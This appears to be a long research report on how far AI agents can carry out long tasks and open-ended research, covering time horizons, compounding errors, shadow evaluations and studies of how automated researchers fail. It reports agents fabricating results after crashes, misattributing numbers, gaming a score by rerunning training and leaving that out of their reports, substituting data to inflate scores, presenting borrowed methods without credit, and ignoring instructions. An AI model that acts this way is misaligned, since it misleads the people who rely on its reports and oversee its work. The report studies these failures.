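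Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence about how the hazard changes during a task. Under a constant hazard, four attempts at a task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a task four times as long. The task length at which all four attempts succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, even if some tasks are harder than others. Zhao cites fits by Merlet Echavarría to METR's data in which this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this means that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what the Weibull fits seemed to show.

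That reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success falls with length for a reason unrelated to how far the agent has got. Zhao shows that researchers generally can't detect this problem from a record of which tasks an agent finished, and have to check the agent's work partway through.

Zhao therefore gave language models long chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, and the 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. The drop was larger for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b,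 at about 31 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

In a further experiment on the Qwen model, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more steps had little effect when the lists were the same length. These are small models doing an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents. But the results show that the error rate *e*, which is constant in the simple formula, can depend on the length of the task.

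### METR's update of November 2026

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's chart of horizons over time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

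*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This fits the earlier figures. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to a 40-hour week takes a little over five doublings, or one every four months or slightly less over the 20 months between METR's first paper and its update. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

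METR had to change its tasks because the best models were solving almost everything in the old collection. When a model rarely fails, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate starts to drop. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

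The November update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Cotra's employer METR as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing several experts on a task that takes a week or more is slow and expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. Open-ended tasks need people to judge the answers. METR has only a few of these tasks, and models still fall short on them.

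Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount changes every horizon by the same proportion, so the growth rate stays the same.

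An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it could bias the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger collection of tasks in January, most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, which gives some reassurance about the horizons.

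Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in horizons took relatively little improvement in AI ability, and a constant doubling time across both ranges would hide this.

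METR's figures also don't transfer directly to work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's chart is good evidence that agents can handle well-specified tasks of increasing length, but much weaker evidence about how long they can work unsupervised on ordinary assignments.

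### When a model sees its own mistakes

An agent can fail at a long task because it doesn't know how to do it, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a plan it understands. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second cause by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Models that could do a simple task still failed when the task got longer.

Part of the cause was what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model becomes more likely to err when its context, the text it is working from, contains its own earlier errors. Long contexts alone don't account for this effect. A plausible explanation is that a language model continues the text it is given, and another mistake may be a more natural continuation of a text full of mistakes. The increase in errors doesn't by itself establish that explanation.

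With self-conditioning, steps are not independent, because one error makes later errors more likely. Suppose an agent's error rate is 1% per step until it makes a mistake and 3% afterwards. Its chance of a perfect run does not change, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake. But it is less likely to recover from a mistake and finish without another. After an error at step 50 of a 100-step task, its chance of completing the remaining 50 steps without another error is 22% instead of 61%, even if it fixes the original mistake.

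Larger models were no less prone to the effect. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect and also enabled the model to carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Today's leading agents generally reason this way, so they are probably less prone to self-conditioning than models that answered immediately. This is an inference from the 2025 experiments, and it is uncertain how much of the effect persists in agents that work for days and accumulate long records of failed attempts. Zhao's two models also reasoned before answering and still did worse on longer tasks, but the length of the input was a large part of the problem there.

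If old errors in the context harm the model's later work, a scaffold could remove them by starting a fresh copy of the model with the corrected code and a short summary. But the summary might omit something important, such as why an earlier approach failed, and the new copy might then try that approach again.

### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

Two agents could each score 60% on a set of 100 tasks in different ways. One might solve the same 60 tasks every time, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its successes change from run to run. A research team could learn which tasks to give the first agent but would have to check everything the second one did.

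METR's data lie between these extremes, closer to the consistent agent. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that an agent's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the apparent randomness in an average score is therefore a stable difference between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means that the agent behaves similarly when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness means that it still works when someone rewords the instructions or a tool fails. Predictability means that its confidence indicates when it will be right. Safety depends on whether it respects constraints and how much damage its failures do.

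An agent can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, an agent that always makes the same harmful mistake is perfectly consistent. If an agent often fails but says when it is unsure, it may be easier to work with than a more accurate one that always sounds certain, because the user knows which results to check.

The paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This is evidence that capability can improve without much improvement in reliability, but it is weaker evidence of how reliable today's agents are, because the models tested are now several generations old. Reliability is also easy to measure incorrectly. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated the consistency of outcomes, and the current version corrects it.

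### Does compounding error put a ceiling on autonomous work?

However small the error rate *e* is, (1 − *e*)ⁿ approaches zero as *n* grows. Sceptics who conclude from this that agents will never do very long projects on their own are assuming that the error rate will stay the same, that every error is fatal, and that the agent has no way of going back.

The error rate has fallen. In the half-life model, doubling the horizon is equivalent to halving the hazard, so the horizon's growth from one hour to about forty implies that the hazard per minute of human work fell by a factor of about 40 in under two years. A formula with a fixed *e* describes one model on one kind of task, so it can't predict how long a task the next model will complete.

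Errors are also often harmless. Most of the changes Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried failed, but each attempt started from the last version that worked, so the failures did not accumulate.

The same idea works for a task whose steps depend on one another. Suppose the 100-step task with a 1% error rate is divided into ten stages, with a check after each. A stage of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time. If the agent can try each stage up to three times, and the check always detects a bad result, the agent completes the whole task about 99% of the time, up from 37%. This takes about 110 steps on average, a tenth more than before, plus the checks.

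The success rate then depends on how reliably the checks catch errors. If they miss one bad stage in ten, it falls from 99% to about 90%. The agent also has to know which stage to repeat. If an error surfaces 40 steps after it happened, the agent may have to redo several stages or search through work that looked fine at the time.

Retries help much less when failures are not independent. On the tasks of about two hours that METR gave it, GPT-5 had mixed results on a third and always failed another third. Unlimited attempts and a perfect check would have helped only with the tasks on which its results were mixed. Retrying can overcome bad luck, but an agent that lacks a skill or misunderstands the goal will usually fail again. It may need a different approach, a better model or help from a person.

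Zhao's experiments give the sceptic a better argument than simple compounding does. If steps become harder because the task is longer, checks and retries may not restore the success rate of a short task, since every retry takes place inside the long one. Dividing the work among separate agents with short contexts could avoid this, but only where the parts are separable. METR deliberately chooses long tasks that can't be split up this way, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

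Errors therefore compound and limit autonomous work when nobody catches them. An agent can work for a very long time on a task like speeding up training code without changing its output, because a program can check every stage. But if the agent compares two training methods unfairly, the code still runs and every stage passes its tests, so the mistake affects every later experiment that builds on the result.

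## Can AI agents carry out open-ended research?

Open-ended research has no automatic score, so a test of it needs some other standard. Researchers have had agents' work judged by anonymous conference reviewers or by scientists who had written unpublished papers on the same question, and have compared it with the known findings of earlier studies. The meaning of a good score depends largely on which of these methods is used.

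### Blind peer review

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI, was an early attempt to automate a whole research project, from idea to finished paper. Its second version explores a branching tree of experiments and writes up the results. In 2025, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

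Workshops are side events with lower standards than the main conference, and this one accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three ordinary papers would be accepted, so one acceptance out of three is not evidence of unusually good work. Zochi, a system from Intology, met a higher standard the same year with a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. But people prepared the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the referees.

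Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another of the main machine-learning conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers often have only a few hours, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. Since automated systems produce papers cheaply, a developer can submit many, publicise the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. An acceptance shows that a paper looked competent to a busy specialist, but it is much weaker evidence that the finding is true or that the system could get another paper accepted.

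Rejections are also hard to interpret. The agent in systems like these picks its own question, so a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out. That benchmark avoids the ambiguity by having a scientist who worked on the original paper supply the research direction.

### Rediscovering a published finding

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions that published studies have already answered. Its core is 30 studies of how language models behave, taken from leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 and small enough to repeat within a day on modest hardware. The agent receives the research question, the datasets and the criteria for measuring results, and must design the experiments, run them and draw a conclusion. One task, for example, asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in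 a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

To score an answer, a language model splits both the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and matches them up. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's claims that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The final score combines the two:

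F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the U-shape counts as three claims, one each for the start, the middle and the end. An agent that gets two of them right and adds two wrong claims has a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%, which gives an F₁ of 57%. The best agent in the study scored below 50%, and the same agent's results varied widely from run to run.

These agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so the score is out of date. The pattern of errors is more interesting. The agents made most of their errors when planning experiments or drawing conclusions from them, and fewer when writing or running the code.

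A known answer makes wrong conclusions easy to spot, but it also makes the task less open, because somebody has already found a question worth asking and the agent doesn't have to work out what to measure. An agent might also reproduce the paper's finding from its training data, although Wang and colleagues compared models with different training cut-off dates and found no strong evidence of this. The scoring would also penalize an agent that took a different but valid route to a different finding, but Wang and colleagues tracked such cases separately and found few.

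### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave it questions from unpublished papers, so the answers were not online, and asked the papers' authors, who knew the questions thoroughly, to grade its work like a conference submission. In August 2026 they published the results for two papers submitted to that year's NeurIPS.

One paper, by a group that included AISI researchers, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other, by a group that included University of Toronto researchers, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data the model was built to handle. The authors wrote both questions for the agent without hinting at promising approaches.

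Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and access to the web. It could delegate work to subagents, other instances of the model with their own instructions. One subagent acted as referee and saw only the finished paper.

Human help was limited. The team fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper. It also added the sixth day after both agents handed in drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject".

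The authors rejected both papers, with these scores:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of AISI, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of Toronto called this conclusion "a huge leap".

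The agents did far better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except the scaffold bug. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing in the TabPFN project, the agent worked out that a system directory was missing and repaired the machines. Both graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

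The personas agent produced a result that its grader found interesting. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

The agents' papers also appeared honest. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign of hidden or invented experiments. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent had been instructed to double-check their work and caught all five. The agents often began with a more marketable claim and dropped it when the evidence went against it.

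### Why the authors rejected them

Five failures recurred in the logs. The first was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. They also engaged only shallowly with earlier research. The personas paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 cited by the human authors, and the TabPFN paper cited 36, compared with 69.

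The agents responded unimaginatively to criticism. The referee subagent never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to design a better experiment or reframe the question. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

Neither agent went back far enough when an approach failed. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having got some encouraging results from one of them. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Either agent could have started a subagent without the record of failed attempts,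 but they rarely did. The test may have encouraged this behavior, because agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

Both agents also managed their resources badly. They could check their remaining time and money at any time, yet each left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour because they learned about work from text by and about people.

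The agents also drifted from their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early and later ignored them. One never used the credit it had for the best external reviewing tool. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

Dropping an idea after one small test is probably the most damaging of these habits, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right. A small experiment would detect the effect only 40% of the time if it existed, and would show a false effect 5% of the time if it did not. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

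(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21.

The negative result lowered the chance that the idea is right only a little, from 30% to 21%, which is a poor reason to abandon it for good. If the experiment had been large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would have lowered the chance to about 4%, and moving on would make sense. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so abandoning each one after a weak test left them with only the least interesting ones.

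### A different model and scaffold

To check whether the scaffold had caused the earlier problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, and by the time it began to test one at a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The experiments were again too small, and the paper contributed nothing new. The one clear improvement was that the agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

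The evidence consists of only two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias could have moved a score by a point, but it does not explain why the agents' own referee kept rejecting the papers or why the papers exceeded the page limit.

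A harder problem is that nobody knows how well a person would have done in six days. The human researchers spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, but the agents were given only one question from each paper and stopped with money left. The graders' main complaints were about which experiments the agents chose, and more time would not obviously have improved those choices.

### InnovationEval

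*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from a test by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines an open-ended task with a numerical score. The agent has to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the recent paper describing SDPO.

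Epoch measured success as a share of the improvement that SDPO achieves over the existing method. On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35%, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the parts of Sol's work that fell within the task, the share dropped to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

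Anyone who read only the agents' reports would have thought the agents had succeeded. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their working notes show that they knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's report left them out. Both reports also spent a lot of space explaining mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

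Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave the agents a number to raise, but the tests also differed in many other ways, including the models and the instructions.

While Epoch was preparing its results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing them could no longer show whether an agent would invent the method, only whether one that knew the idea could make it work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. It presented the method without mentioning SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. In a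 separate run, Epoch gave the paper to the older Fable 5. None of these runs matched the original SDPO.

Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work, so ideas were not the only thing missing. This also makes the good engineering marks in the shadow evaluations harder to interpret, because getting a program to run is easier than getting a method to work. When a method disappoints, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or a setting needs changing. Weaker agents in the NanoGPT speedrun made the same kind of mistake as Fable 5.1 when they dropped good ideas after one unlucky run.

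InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, which sets a high standard. SDPO is a published success, and many capable people given 3,000 GPU-hours would fail to invent anything as good. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so it may be a poor guide to what the company's best models can do. Even with those limits, Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

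### METR's judgement tasks

METR has tested smaller pieces of research judgement. In one task from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is a fair sample of open-ended work, because the designer has to find an ability worth measuring and foresee how a model might score well without having it. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

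In the same account, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". It is unclear how this fits with the statement that none of the designs was useful. The bar may be lower than usefulness, or the two statements may refer to different sets of models. Either way, the ratings have improved, although Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

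Models' ability to score arguments is easier to track over time. The non-profit Redwood Research has built a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) used in September to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. It contains over a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety (Todd, 2026, *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*). Experts and a model each score the arguments, and the benchmark measures how closely their scores agree. Models' agreement with the experts has risen steadily for three years, and Todd calculates that models would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. However, judging other people's arguments is only part of research, and an agent could become good at it without producing worthwhile arguments of its own.

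METR has also seen weak judgement in a model that was excellent at programming. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested could do. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR (2026) reported that its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

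### Missing judgement, or old models and poor scaffolds?

These failures may mean that agents lack research judgement and that better tools and bigger budgets will not supply it. They could also be specific to the models and imperfect scaffolds tested, in which case the results are already out of date.

There is some evidence that the scaffolds contributed to the failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and five in the personas project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. But both projects failed in the same way despite the different number of restarts, and the failures recurred in Codex, which did not have this bug. In an earlier experiment, a similar set-up with the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself, so OpenClaw can evidently support a long project when the goal is clear.

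After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues also tried to repair the scaffold by giving Fable 5 the logs and asking it to prevent the failures they had seen. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped one rule for another without addressing the main problems. A better scaffold might still help, for instance by forcing an agent to start over after repeated rejections. But someone would have to know when to force a restart, which is much of the judgement the agents lacked.

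The age of the models is a more serious objection. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without its reasoning mode and wrote papers so much worse that the team never sent them to the graders. With reasoning on, the literature reviews were better and the writing was clearer, so at least part of the problem shrinks as models improve. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year ago would have.

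Todd argues more generally that sceptics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. In Todd's view, AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify but is catching up quickly. Part of the evidence is a benchmark of "research taste", in which a model designs experiments to optimise some outcome, such as a fine-tuned model's performance, and scores higher if it needs less computing power. Scores began to improve faster around the start of 2026. The benchmark measures skill at choosing experiments, which the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, but it does not test the choice of research question because the goal and the scoring method are provided.

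The two readings are compatible. The agents tested lacked judgement across different models, scaffolds and kinds of task, but the results don't imply that later models will lack it too. A more recent test gave agents 25 machine-learning problems for which they had to devise their own experiments and measures within 12 hours. All five models fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). This suggests the gap was still open in November but doesn't show how quickly it is closing.

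To measure how fast models are improving at open-ended research, researchers would have to give the same questions to successive generations of models, but such questions quickly stop being a fair test because models can find the answers. The personas paper is now public, so a new model could look up its findings. SDPO was already in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 when Epoch tested them. Kirgis and colleagues planned further shadow evaluations on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Each evaluation needs authors willing to spend days grading. If the scores on those papers are higher, it will be hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from easier questions.

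## What errors do automated researchers make, and why?

In failed automated research projects, the code often runs without trouble but the report does not match the work behind it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 research projects by agents. They built 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific fields, and eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task once. The researchers told each agent what earlier work had found and what remained unexplained, but not how the published study had resolved it. The agent then had to plan a study, run experiments, write a report and review its own work. Seventy of the tasks had no score to aim for.

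Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data, and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge then searched all 800 runs for those patterns and found 12,712 cases, about 16 per run. Crashes, numerical errors and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of these cases.

The judge is fairly accurate. In 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts agreed with 85% of the patterns it reported, and it missed about a fifth of the patterns they found. But no comparable count exists for human research, which surely contains some of the same faults, so the figures are better for comparing kinds of error than for deciding how bad agents are.

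Most of the errors in this and similar studies arise in one of seven ways:

| Error | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Faulty code that still runs | The program finishes but does something the agent did not intend |
| Fabrication | The agent reports a number or an experiment that was never produced |
| Misattribution | The agent reports a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run |
| Data leakage and selective reporting | Test results influence the choice of model, or the agent reports only the flattering results |
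| Reward hacking | The agent raises the score in a way that does not serve its purpose |
| Lost instructions and memory | The agent ignores a rule or repeats an experiment that has already failed |
| Unsupported conclusions | The experiment is real, but the agent claims more than it shows |

One error can lead to another. For example, an agent whose code crashes may invent the missing result and then draw a conclusion from it.

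### Faulty code that still runs

Engineering faults are more prominent in a study from Amazon. For *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) spent twelve weeks running loops like Karpathy's on two parts of the company's book recommendation system. One part finds books similar to those a customer has bought, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and each experiment took less than an hour on one GPU.

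In the more expensive system, a bug in the code that divides work among GPUs sent 70 million pieces of text to a single GPU, which processed them for more than 10 hours. Nothing alerted the agent because the code didn't crash. The bug only wasted time and money, whereas the misplaced line in the invented length-penalty project would change the result.

Timeouts, memory shortages and similar faults spoiled 18% of the expensive experiments. In the worst run of the cheaper system, 11 of 30 experiments failed in a row because the evaluation program exceeded its ten-minute limit, and the failures stopped only when a person intervened. These shares can't be compared with the 7.9% in AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' collection, because that figure is a share of failures rather than of experiments. But they suggest that tests in a benchmark's sandbox miss some of the trouble agents have with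 a company's real machines.

Across more than 220 experiments, Chandran and colleagues also saw agents keep making small changes to an idea long after this had stopped improving results, and propose expensive experiments without considering the cost. The loops were still useful. In the expensive system, the share of cases in which the six most similar books included the customer's next purchase rose from 3.8% to about 6.9%. The agents started from a version that had taken engineers four weeks of work.

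### Fabrication

The best-known figure on fabrication, often quoted as a rate of 80%, comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The paper collected 201 research tasks from conference workshops and selected ten for a test of experimental work. In eight of the ten, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments.

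In the logs, fabrication typically began when the code crashed or a software package was missing. The agent then generated plausible numbers to fill the gap, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. Some of the numbers were implausible. For example, one human reviewer noticed a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5.

Ten tasks are a small sample, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has long been superseded. In AutoResearchEval, the judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. All three models ran in the same scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain the difference. The number of runs with invented sources ranged from 13 for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5 mini.

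Other failures varied much less between models. Over all 45 patterns, the judge counted 1,396 cases for Opus 4.8, the lowest total, and 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max, the highest. A better model therefore seems to reduce fabrication far more than it reduces other errors, so a low fabrication rate doesn't show that an agent's reports are sound.

### Misattribution

A paper can contain a real number that is wrong for the sentence it appears in. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for such numbers in papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents follow up recent scientific papers. Nine agents had written 135 papers, of which only 21 had passed the benchmark's integrity check. The check records only that a paper failed, though commentators tend to call such failures fabrication.

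Team members labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and compared them with the agents' own files. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings or other numbers. The files supported 158 of the results. Of the 53 they did not support, 47 appeared in the files as something else and 6 did not appear at all. The sample contained too many easily traced numbers, and correcting for this puts the share of unsupported results that appeared as something else at 81%.

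One paper reported the baseline's accuracy as that of its proposed method. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of several. Even the six missing numbers may not be fabrications, since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents' files contain so many numbers. As a control, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the shifted numbers also matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and look like a real number reported in the wrong place. One of the 47, a multiplier of 1.57, matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. Cases where a paper confuses two closely related quantities are much more convincing.

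The benchmark's own records also suggest careless reporting more than cheating. Its AI judge found that the paper misdescribed the code in 52% of the checks for that error, and found hard-coded results in 1% of the checks for those. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when there had been nine.

The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra never failed the check on whether the paper matched the code, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed it 28% of the time, compared with 56–84% for the six weakest agents. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its grades may have been biased. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's agents still came out ahead of Anthropic's and the open-weight models. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the pass rate depends heavily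 on which model is judging.

### Four planted tests

Data leakage and selective reporting are hard to see in a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) therefore tested two automated researchers in situations designed to reveal these problems. Both systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, are open-source and can take a project from idea to paper. The task was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They invented this task so that the models could not have seen it in training.

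The first test measured whether the systems favored easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names but came with the best known score on each, and a high score indicated an easy dataset. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it saw the scores, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

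Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory for data leakage by secretly reversing 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that didn't use the test labels could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Neither system had, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 97–100% in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the data with a subset or with synthetic data it had generated. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. The systems' papers did not always mention the substitutions, so readers would have taken the scores as results on the original data.

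The third test gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Mislabelled test examples made one measure look worse than the other. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately reported only the measure with the better score. The order of the instructions affected Agent Laboratory's choice, and it always reported only the shape measure when that came first. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but sometimes substituted a measure it had not been asked to use.

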